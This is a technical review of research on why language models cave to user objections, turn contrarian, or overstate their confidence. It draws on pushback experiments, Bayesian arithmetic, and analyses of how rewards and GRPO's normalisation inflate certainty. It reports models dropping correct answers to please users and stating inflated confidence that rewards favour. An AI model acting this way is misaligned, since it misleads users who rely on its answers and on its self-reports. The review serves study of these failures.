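The most publicised result of this kind comes from *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and the researchers got some models to deny that carbon dioxide is the main driver of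 climate change. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) adds that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

About eight in ten of the reversals came at the first disagreement, before the user had claimed any expertise. That is a share of the answers that changed, not of all challenges, though some of the publicity suggests that models give in 80% of the time. The reversals show that models don't hold their position every time a user objects. Because the researchers challenged only right answers, the test could detect sycophancy or firmness, but not contrarian replies to a user who is right.

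### Two quantities behind every reply

How far an objection ought to move a model depends on how sure the model was and on how much weight the objection deserves. On a question with two possible answers, Bayes' rule combines them:

odds after the objection = odds before × (1 − q)/q

Here the odds are the odds that the model's first answer is right, and q is the probability that someone who makes such an objection is right. If q is 80%, the objection should divide the odds by four. Suppose a model is right 68% of the time on some kind of question. If its confidence is also 68%, the objection should lower it to 35%, and the model should switch answers. If tuning has inflated its confidence to 97%, the same objection lowers it only to 89%, and at that confidence the model should keep its answer. The adjustment for the objection is correct in both cases, so overconfidence alone makes the model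 contrarian when the user is right.

A model that gives too much weight to an objection is sycophantic, however well calibrated it was beforehand, and one that gives too little is contrarian. So a model can be both overconfident and sycophantic if it starts out too sure and then gives too much weight to the objection.

In Saadat and Nemzer's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped nine correct answers after "Are you sure?" and 93 after "You are wrong!". Both challenges followed the same first answers, so a difference in initial confidence can't explain the gap. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern, dropping 72 correct answers after the question and 30 after the denial. Presumably the two models had learned different responses to the two phrases.

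Their evidence on confidence is less informative. They asked each model how sure it was of each answer, from 1 to 100, then added that number to its score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13,795, which they take as a sign of good calibration. But the score also depends on accuracy, and a model with Gemini's accuracy that said "100" every time would have scored 13,800. The score therefore doesn't show whether the firmest model was the best calibrated or was nearly certain of everything.

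### Too attached to an answer, too sensitive to dissent

An experiment at Google DeepMind and University College London managed to separate the two quantities. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to pick the latitude of a city from two options. They read its confidence from its token probabilities, after correcting these with a temperature of 3.3. A second prompt then told Gemma that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had picked the same answer or the opposite one. In a neutral condition, the adviser's answer was blanked out. (The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could make it give any advice they liked.)

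In half of the conditions, Gemma's first answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. A language model has no record of an exchange beyond the text it is given, so this removed all trace of the earlier choice. The same experiment is impossible with people, because they remember what they said.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice opposed its answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. With its answer visible and the advice blanked out, it never changed its answer, and its confidence was 21 points higher than the evidence justified, although it had received no new information since the first turn. This fits the own-answer test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in which models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn.

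Gemma also reacted too strongly to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. When the answer was visible, the ratio for opposing advice was 2.0, after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the confidence boost from seeing it. Gemma usually changed a hidden answer if its initial confidence was below 77%, even when the adviser who disagreed had a stated accuracy of 50%, which is chance on a two-option question.

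A rough calculation with these averages shows how the two errors interact. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall 17 points to 63%, so it should keep its answer. If the answer is hidden, its confidence falls 2.58 times as far, to about 37%, and it switches answers. If the answer is visible, the fall is twice as large as it should be, which would leave its confidence at 46%, but the 21-point boost raises it to 67% and Gemma keeps its answer. In an ordinary chat the earlier answer is always visible, so both errors are present and partly cancel. In the experiment, Gemma's confidence after opposing advice was 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible.

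Simple copying doesn't explain why Gemma sticks to its answers. On a task where Gemma only had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. When its own answer was left in place, it kept it more than 90% of the time.

GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. The objection in this experiment came from another model, and a user's objection might have more or less influence. Kumaran and colleagues also didn't compare base models with tuned ones, so tuning may have caused both errors, one or neither.

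### Yielding to users and yielding to evidence

Shapira and colleagues found that a model's deference to users and its deference to other sources tend to rise and fall together. They gave multiple-choice questions to four frontier models and added a claim in favour of another answer, sometimes as the user's belief and sometimes as the view of an expert, a reference work or a search tool. Researchers often explain sycophancy as a side effect of training for human approval, but if this were the only cause, a model could learn to defer less to users and remain just as open to a textbook.

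The models followed credible sources more often than they followed users, and followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. When a user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. The user's false belief influenced the models about as much when the prompt said that only a private grader, marking for factual accuracy, would read the answer. This counts against the idea that the models were seeking the user's approval, although a habit learned from approval could persist when no user will read the answer.

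Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of suggestions from users and 98% of those from credible sources. Claude Opus 5, from the same developer, adopted only 21% and 27%. On half of the questions in this comparison, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion pointed to the right answer. So even if Opus 5 never followed a bad suggestion, it would have accepted only 54% of the good ones from credible sources and 42% of the good ones from users. None of the other studies has clearer evidence of contrarian behaviour, and this evidence comes from the least sycophantic model.

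Overconfidence could explain this, as Shapira and colleagues point out, because a model that gives its own answer a higher probability is less likely to change it, whoever disagrees. To hold confidence constant, they changed one model at a time, using system prompts that warned against deferring to the user. The prompts mentioned no other source, yet they also made the models less likely to follow experts and textbooks. Among the frontier models, the reduction in deference to users and the reduction in deference to these other sources had a correlation of 0.87. Training against sycophancy may over-correct in the same way.

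They then looked for a shared mechanism in two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they estimated how much each of a model's several billion weights contributed to the sycophantic replies, then set the top 1,000 to zero. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and new kinds of pressure, and general ability hardly changed. But the altered models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, including corrections that were right. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of deference to outside sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples. Sycophancy and deference to outside sources therefore share some of their mechanism, but far from all of it.

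### Room to reconsider

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that part of the link may come from how researchers run their tests. Lee asked three Qwen3 models and OLMo-2 7B multiple-choice questions, objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and varied how much each model could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B dropped 8.4% of its right answers on MMLU and fixed 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it dropped 13.6% and fixed 43.2%. The objection lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points at the shorter limit (a change within the margin of error) and raised it by 5.7 points at the longer one.

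Whether an objection helps depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If a is its accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it fixes and k the share of right answers it drops, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·c − a·k

The objection therefore helps only when a is below c/(c + k). That threshold is 76% for Qwen3-4B with full replies, and the model began at 66%. For GPT-5.2's response to "Are you sure?" in *Certainty robustness*, the formula gives a threshold of about 14%, far below the model's starting 66.5%.

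Short replies can make a model look stubborn when it just hasn't had space to find its mistake. In an extreme case, Lee made OLMo-2 answer immediately, and it never changed an answer, right or wrong. With full replies, it dropped 19.7% of its right answers and fixed 33.7% of its wrong ones. It opened about 80% of those full replies with a concession to the user, so its wording didn't indicate whether it would change its answer.

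To test whether one tendency leads models both to fix wrong answers and to drop right ones, Lee trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state after the objection. The classifier learned to predict which wrong answers the model would fix, and Lee then used it to predict which right answers the model would drop. It improved on predictions from the model's initial confidence in all three models tested when replies were short, but added nothing when they were full. Similarly, when Qwen3-4B answered immediately, a single adjustment to its internal activity cut caving from 6.1% to zero and self-correction from 13.8% to 1.5%.

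This doesn't overturn what Shapira and colleagues found. Lee's models had at most 8 billion weights, and the user in Lee's experiments offered no alternative answer, so the model could rely only on its own reasoning. When the user cites an expert or a textbook, the model can adopt that claim without any reasoning. It remains open whether Opus 5 would accept more good corrections, and still resist bad ones, if it first reworked each problem.

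Lee's results also show that confidence only partly protects a right answer. With full replies, Qwen3-4B's initial confidence predicted which right answers it would keep, with an AUC of about 0.80. But it still dropped 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. Inflated confidence can make a model contrarian, as the arithmetic above shows, but it does not determine how much weight the model gives to an objection. That weight differs greatly even between two Claude models, so it needs a separate explanation.

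## The case that the objective is the cause

Researchers who blame the objective argue that a model can score well on it while being overconfident and contrarian. Training on raw text scores a model's probabilities, and accurate probabilities score best. Tuning mostly scores the answer, by whether it is right or whether people like it, and a model can do well on either measure while greatly overstating its certainty. If the examples reward a model for holding its position against users who are wrong, but never for conceding to users who are right, a contrarian model can get the highest score. On this view, a better algorithm wouldn't help, because it would only fit the model more closely to the same flawed objective.

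### What each score rewards

Suppose a model is given a large set of questions that it can't tell apart. Each has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right on 70% of them. Under the log loss used to train on raw text, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, where it is 0.61 per question. At a probability of 0.99, the average rises to 1.39, because the loss is very large on the questions where B is right.

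Suppose the log loss is replaced with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that still picks A 70% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one that always picks A earns 0.70. The best policy therefore raises A's probability from 70%, which was calibrated under the log loss, to 100%, which is 30 points too high because A is still right only 70% of the time.

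Stated confidence is different because the correctness reward ignores any percentage the model writes after its answer. The model earns 0.70 on average whether it writes 70% or 99%, so even a small bonus for sounding sure can determine which figure it writes. If a judge adds 0.05 times the stated confidence, writing 70% earns 0.735 and writing 99% earns 0.7495. Any bonus of this kind, however small, makes 100% the best figure to write.

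Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward that does depend on the percentage. It is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that same 1 or 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the stated confidence, the average reward works out as:

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

When the model's chance of being right, p, is 0.7, stating 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, and stating 99% gives about 0.41. The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals p, and the first term grows with p, so the model gets the highest average reward by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's probability accurately.

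This depends on the choice of penalty. The squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability earns the best average score. The logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome is another, but it has no lower limit, and Damani and colleagues show that adding it to a correctness reward can favour wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an obviously wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score zero.

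### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

The same arithmetic applies to declining to answer. When a test marks answers only as right or wrong, "I don't know" scores zero, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that mark answers this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten influential evaluations and finds that only WildBench gives credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

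A benchmark doesn't itself change a model's weights, but it can influence training if developers use its scores to choose between training recipes, or use the same marking as a reward. This kind of marking explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence, because a model loses no marks by saying that its best guess is only a guess.

### Sharpening at the exact optimum

Even with RLHF's KL penalty, the best policy can be much more certain than the reference model. The formula used earlier for hedged and flat wording also applies to rival answers. Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the reward model scores the first answer one point higher, and β is 0.5. The optimum multiplies the odds of 1.5 by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which gives odds of about 11 and a split of about 92% to 8%. If the first answer is right 60% of the time on questions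 like this, the reference model was calibrated and the optimal policy is 32 points too confident. Removing every flaw from the training algorithm would bring the model closer to 92%, because that is the optimum of the objective.

Sharpening requires a difference in reward. If both answers score the same, the optimum stays at 60/40, and if the second answer scores one point higher, the split becomes 17/83. To make a model more certain in general, the reward has to favour answers that the reference model already considers likely. This is plausible, because a reward model is usually an altered copy of a language model and may share many of its beliefs. If the reward rose in proportion to the logarithm of the reference model's probability, the optimum would be the reference distribution at a lower temperature, and a single higher temperature would undo the change exactly. In that case, we would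 expect Kadavath and colleagues' repair, which used a temperature of 2.5, to work, but it doesn't show that their model became overconfident this way.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, 92% is correct if a one-point difference in reward really is such strong evidence, and the model is overconfident if it isn't. They note that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs.

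Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call a related effect "preference collapse". Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point difference in reward means that about 73% of judges prefer the first answer. A model that matched this split would give that answer 73% of the time, but the optimum in the example gives it 92% of the time, so the minority's choice rarely appears. Xiao, Li and colleagues propose a different penalty, whose optimum reproduces the judges' split. The bias they describe comes from the original penalty, which is part of the objective as defined here, although their title, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, seems to attribute it to the algorithm.

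Training on checkable answers often has no KL penalty. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and a reward for correctness alone. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. They argue that this follows from the objective, because any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. The objective implies only that an optimal policy never gives a wrong answer it could have avoided, since a policy that divides its probability among several right responses scores just as well.

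Certainty about the right answer is justified on the training questions. Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that a model trained to be this certain will also be certain on similar questions that it gets wrong. That seems likely, but a model's behavior on new questions depends on the network and the training method as well as the objective.

### Reward models that favour certainty

A reward learned from people's judgements depends on how sure an answer sounds. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models, and added a line stating a confidence between 0 and 10. The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when the stated confidence was high (7 to 10) than when it was low (0 to 3), whether judges had preferred or rejected that answer. When the better answer had the low number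 and the worse answer had the high one, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the numbers.

One of the models tested this way was trained with DPO, and the reward implied by its probabilities had the same bias. On CommonsenseQA, models tuned with PPO and with DPO both stated mostly high confidence, while the supervised models they started from stated a wider range of confidence levels. Two methods with similar objectives moved confidence in the same direction, as we would expect if the objective is the cause.

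Leng and colleagues then tried two ways of correcting the bias. In PPO-M, they trained the reward model further so that high stated confidence raised the score of a preferred answer and lowered the score of a rejected one. In PPO-C, they left the reward model alone but removed the confidence line before it scored the answer, then added a bonus or penalty that depended on both the score and the stated confidence. For example, an answer that scores one point above the recent average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%.

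Their best evidence about the cause comes from comparing PPO-M with ordinary PPO. Both used the same algorithm, starting model and prompts, some of which asked the model for its confidence, so only the reward model differed. For Llama3-8B answering directly, the ordinary reward model raised average ECE over six tests from 0.426 to 0.459. The corrected reward model produced 0.375, and its ECE was lower on all six tests. With the ordinary reward model, stated confidence also stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on every test.

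The results for standard PPO, with no prompts that asked for confidence, fit the argument less well. Leng and colleagues report that it made calibration worse than in the supervised model, but their figures for Llama3-8B show a lower ECE in nine of twelve comparisons (six tests, each with and without step-by-step reasoning). In Mistral-7B, direct answers had a higher ECE on five of the six tests, but by less than two points. Llama's gain in accuracy may explain part of its improvement, since ECE falls when an overconfident model gets more answers right. Still, the reward model's bias clearly harmed calibration only when the training included explicit statements of confidence for it to score. People rarely state confidence as a number in ordinary conversation, but they do use words such as "definitely" and "perhaps", and the same bias may apply to those.

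### Changing the reward and keeping the algorithm

Damani and colleagues compared their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), with reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness. They used GRPO to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions.

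The correctness-only model ended with an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37. These add up to 1, as they would if the model claimed to be certain of every answer. Its confidence had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Bereket and Leskovec blame overconfidence on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but Damani and colleagues had removed that step, so it can't explain the correctness-only model's certainty.

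The two versions differed in more than their reward. During training, the RLCR model practised stating its confidence, after first writing an analysis of its uncertainty, while the correctness-only model had to give a confidence figure only when tested. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to write this analysis too, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the RLCR model's answers raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward evidently mattered more than the analysis, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from that of the practice at stating confidence.

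In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used PPO and a logarithmic score to train a tuned model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on trivia questions. They generated each answer first and trained only the statement of confidence that followed, to remove any incentive to give absurd answers. The ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Without further training, the ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but the change on CommonsenseQA, from 0.282 to 0.293, was well within the margin of error.

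They also tested PPO-M and PPO-C on the trivia questions and found ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361, close to the untrained model's. One likely reason is that neither correction is a proper scoring rule, which would give the model the highest expected reward for stating its actual confidence. In PPO-C, the bonus changes linearly with stated confidence, so the model maximizes its expected bonus by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below average.

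Ma, Wen and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but lost some accuracy in mathematics, particularly on the harder tests. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy was 40.0% with ordinary GRPO and 32.8% with RLCR. Their alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward adjusts only the tokens it applies to. The table compares the four studies' results for stated confidence. The figures for Leng and colleagues are averages calculated from their results for Llama3-8B with direct answers.

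| Study and test | Reward used in training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other tests | None (base model) | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, TriviaQA | None (tuned model) | 63.1% | 0.346 |
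| | Logarithmic score | 63.1% | 0.023 |
| Ma, Wen and colleagues, five mathematics tests | None (Qwen3-8B) | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| | Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| | RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| | DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Leng and colleagues, six tests | None (supervised model) | 51.5% | 0.426 |
| | Ordinary reward model, with confidence prompts | 53.8% | 0.459 |
| | PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 |
| | PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 |

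In the correctness-only rows, the reward did not always worsen calibration. It lowered the ECE in both studies on the kinds of question used in training, because accuracy rose a lot while confidence was already too high to rise much. But on Damani and colleagues' six other tests, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

DCPO is also weaker evidence for the objective than its results suggest, because it changes the method as well. When Ma, Wen and colleagues removed the separation between the two sets of tokens, the ECE doubled from 0.128 to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3%. Their explanation is that, in an overconfident model, the updates that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. In Damani and colleagues' formula, the two goals don't conflict at the optimum, where accuracy and honesty both raise the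 reward. Both results can hold, because the goals can still interfere with each other during training, before the model reaches that optimum.

DCPO's reward for confidence raises another difficulty. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that combines the answer's correctness with the share of the model's attempts at the question that were right. If the target were only the answer's correctness, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would incur an average penalty of 0.42 for a stated confidence of 70% and 0.30 for 100%, so the optimum would be overconfident. With only the share of right attempts as the target, the optimum would be close to honest. Yet Ma, Wen and colleagues measured a lower ECE with the first target (0.138) than with the second (0.209), the opposite of what one would expect from the optimum alone.

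### How rewards change a model's response to users

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain in detail how an objective could affect the way a model treats users. They study prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. They first analyze what the reward model learns, and then how training amplifies it.

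In the first stage, judges compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one. For each pair, the analysis converts the share of judges who prefer agreement to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the remainder. If the average over all pairs is positive, the learned reward is higher for agreement on average. A preference for agreement in most pairs doesn't guarantee a positive average. If 60% of judges prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, the average is slightly negative because the tenth pair's log-odds outweigh those of the other nine combined.

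The second stage treats the reward as fixed. If p is the share of replies that agree before training, the optimum changes that share as follows:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct)/Z

Each m is the average of exp(r/β) over replies of that kind, and Z is the average over all replies. Suppose every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correcting one, with β again at 0.5. A model that agreed with a false claim 30% of the time would then agree 76% of the time, but one that started at 1% would reach only 7%, because the rate changes by fewer percentage points when it starts near 0% or 100%. When scores vary within each group, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can raise m_agree enough to increase agreement, even if agreeing replies score lower on average than correcting ones.

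Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often real reward models favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of prompts. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several replies to each prompt from a supervised model and kept the one that scored highest. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. This procedure doesn't update any weights, so a fault in an update rule can't explain the change. The result is some of the strongest evidence that the reward alone can alter how a model responds to users.

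On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the reward favoured correcting the user, as a developer would want, since the user was wrong in every case. But the same mathematics would make a model contrarian if the reward also favoured correction when the user was right. This could happen with the remedy that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose, which penalises replies that agree with the user only when the user's claim is false. If a developer couldn't reliably tell false claims from true ones, some of the penalty would fall on agreement with users who are right, and the best model under that objective would contradict them more often.

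### Training that teaches a model to stand firm

Training against sycophancy can have this side effect. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and asked them again, this time with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer ("I think the answer is", followed by an admission of uncertainty). Models fine-tuned on examples of disagreement with mistaken users accepted the right answer only 35.2% of the time for LLaMA2, 27.4% for Mistral and 46.7% for Qwen2.5. Models without that training, prompted to reason step by step, accepted it 75.2%, 60.9% and 73.3% of the time.

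The rejections count as contrarian because the user was right. But the user admitted to being unsure, so a model with good reason to trust its own answer might fairly have ignored the suggestion. The results also don't include a figure for untrained models without the step-by-step prompt, so the exact effect of the fine-tuning is uncertain.

Beigi and colleagues used a different training procedure that searches for useful lines of reasoning and rewards each step that reduces uncertainty about the right answer. Their models accepted 64.8–79.6% of the valid suggestions and resisted false ones much better than the fine-tuned models did, so a model can learn to resist false suggestions and still accept most valid ones. But the procedure changed the data, the reward and the algorithm together, so the result doesn't show that the objective alone caused the improvement.

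Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, changed the training data and kept the method fixed. They tested four open models in two situations. In the first, the model had answered correctly, and the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the second, the model had answered incorrectly and received evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's belief. They then trained each model with DPO on pairs that taught it to resist pressure, pairs that taught it to accept evidence, or both.

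On all four sets of questions, training against pressure alone made three of the models less likely to yield. In nine of those twelve cases, the model also accepted good evidence less often from a reference note, from the user, or from both. The largest loss was for Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-verification test. It yielded to pressure less often, by 32.9 percentage points, but it also corrected its wrong answers less often, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when it came from the user. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had rarely yielded before the training, which made it yield more.

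The objective offers a simple explanation for the lost corrections. If the user is wrong in every training example, a model that ignores users scores as well as one that weighs what they say. Adding examples of good evidence should then favour the model that weighs what users say, and it did for Llama-3.1-8B on fact verification. Training on both kinds of example still reduced yielding by 26.4 points, and it raised correction by 0.9 points with a reference note and by 9.7 points with evidence from the user.

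This explanation doesn't fit all the results. Across all four models, the combined training still produced a trade-off in seven of sixteen cases. Ma, Zou and colleagues found the same problem with supervised fine-tuning, and when they altered a model's internal activity directly, without training. The parts of each network most responsible for yielding to pressure overlapped heavily with those most responsible for accepting evidence. On one test, the two sets shared between 32 and 45 of their top 50 units. Even if an objective targets only one of these behaviours, the two can be hard to separate when a network produces both with much the same parts.

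### Whether a successful repair identifies the cause

The main objection to the experiments with new rewards is that correcting overconfidence doesn't show what caused it. A reward for honest confidence would push a model towards honest figures whatever had made it overconfident. The base model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.53 before any reinforcement learning, so much of the overconfidence that RLCR removed was there before the correctness reward could have had any effect. Bani-Harouni and colleagues started with a finished chat model, so their results show that a new reward can correct its confidence, but not which part of its earlier training had inflated it.

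Some of the evidence avoids this objection. In Leng and colleagues' comparison, training with the ordinary reward model raised Llama's calibration error (ECE) on five of the six tests, while training with the corrected one lowered it on all six. The sampling experiment by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also used ordinary reward models, and the direction of those models' bias predicted whether agreement would rise or fall. Both experiments show that a biased reward can cause the behaviour. How much it contributed in any particular chat model depends on how strongly that model's reward favoured certainty, and on how much its training let that bias affect the model.

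The objection is strongest for stated confidence when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. An answer then earns the same reward whether the confidence stated with it is modest or inflated, so calibrated and overconfident models can both achieve the highest reward. The objective allows a model to overstate its confidence, but something else must cause it to do so, such as tendencies it had before tuning or the way the algorithm updates the weights.

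## The case that the training method is the cause

A training algorithm can make a model overconfident even when accurate confidence estimates would earn the highest reward. At each step, the algorithm uses a few sampled answers to estimate how to change the weights. If these estimates are biased, thousands of small updates can move the model away from the best policy. Researchers who blame the method therefore look for cases where changing only the algorithm, with the same data and reward, makes overconfidence appear or disappear.

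### One reward, four algorithms

In the cleanest example, Bereket and Leskovec trained models to forecast uncertain events, such as the result of a noisy experiment. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so if a model trained this way ends up overconfident, the objective isn't at fault.

Bereket and Leskovec's first task was artificial. It had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own chance of a "yes", picked at random between 0 and 1. Instead of a language model, they trained a table of adjustable numbers that chose one of 99 percentages for each category. For the second task, they trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. The data came from a laboratory screen of about 2,000 genes, and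 they tested the model on genes that had not appeared in training. They ran both tasks with PPO, RLOO, standard GRPO, and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Algorithm | Artificial task: ECE | AUC | Accuracy | Gene task: ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
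| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial task, the model trained with standard GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for every category below it. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these forecasts are off by 24 points on average, which is the ECE in the table. Accuracy hardly differed between the algorithms because it only depends on whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. But the AUC fell, because a model that forecasts 99% for both a 55% chance and a 95% chance can't rank them.

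On the gene task, the GRPO model's average reward on validation questions began to drop early in training, while the other three models did best near the end. So GRPO was lowering the score it was supposed to raise, which is hard to attribute to the objective.

Bereket and Leskovec also tested clipping, the limit on how far each update can move a token's probability. They made ten updates from each batch of answers, with the limit set at the usual 20% and then at 0.1%. At both limits, the ECE of PPO, RLOO and GRPO without the division stayed at or below 0.008 and that of standard GRPO stayed at 0.239, so only the division made calibration much worse on this task.

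### How the division reverses the signal

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of the model's forecasts are 70% and the other half are 99%. All the forecasts in a group are about this event, so they share one outcome. For each outcome, the table shows the rewards, then the advantage GRPO assigns to a 99% forecast before and after the division.

| | Event happens (70%) | It doesn't (30%) | Average |
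|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for saying 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
| Advantage of 99%, group average subtracted | +0.17 | −1.70 | −0.39 |
| Advantage of 99%, then divided | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

A forecast of 99% scores slightly higher than 70% when the event happens and much lower when it doesn't. Subtracting the group average preserves these margins, so the advantage of 99% is negative on average, as it should be. But the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.17 in the first case and 1.70 in the second, so dividing by it makes the advantage of 99% +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. The average then depends only on how often 99% beats 70%, which is seven times in ten. It becomes +0.4 for 99% and −0.4 for 70%, so training makes the worse forecast more likely. The signs stay the same however the model splits its answers between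 the two forecasts, so this continues until the model no longer answers 70%.

*AlphaBet* gives a general formula for this distortion. With large groups, GRPO updates the model as though each outcome had a different chance of happening:

apparent chance of an outcome ∝ true chance ÷ spread of the rewards when that outcome occurs

In the example, this compares 0.7/0.17 with 0.3/1.70, so the update treats a 70% event as a 96% event. The spread depends on the model's current forecasts, so a feedback loop can start. In simulations, Bereket and Leskovec found that the division did almost no harm while the model's forecasts were distributed evenly over all the percentages. Once the forecasts clustered around the true 70%, GRPO overestimated the advantage of higher figures, and the overestimate grew as the forecasts rose. They found the same pattern when they replaced the logarithm with a squared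 error.

The formula also shows that the distortion can make GRPO's target too cautious. Suppose the model's forecasts for the same event vary between 20% and 60%. The rewards now vary more when the event happens, so for the moment, at least, the update treats it as 60% likely instead of 70%. In both examples, the division shifts the target towards the outcome that the model's forecasts already favour.

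### Beyond simple forecasts

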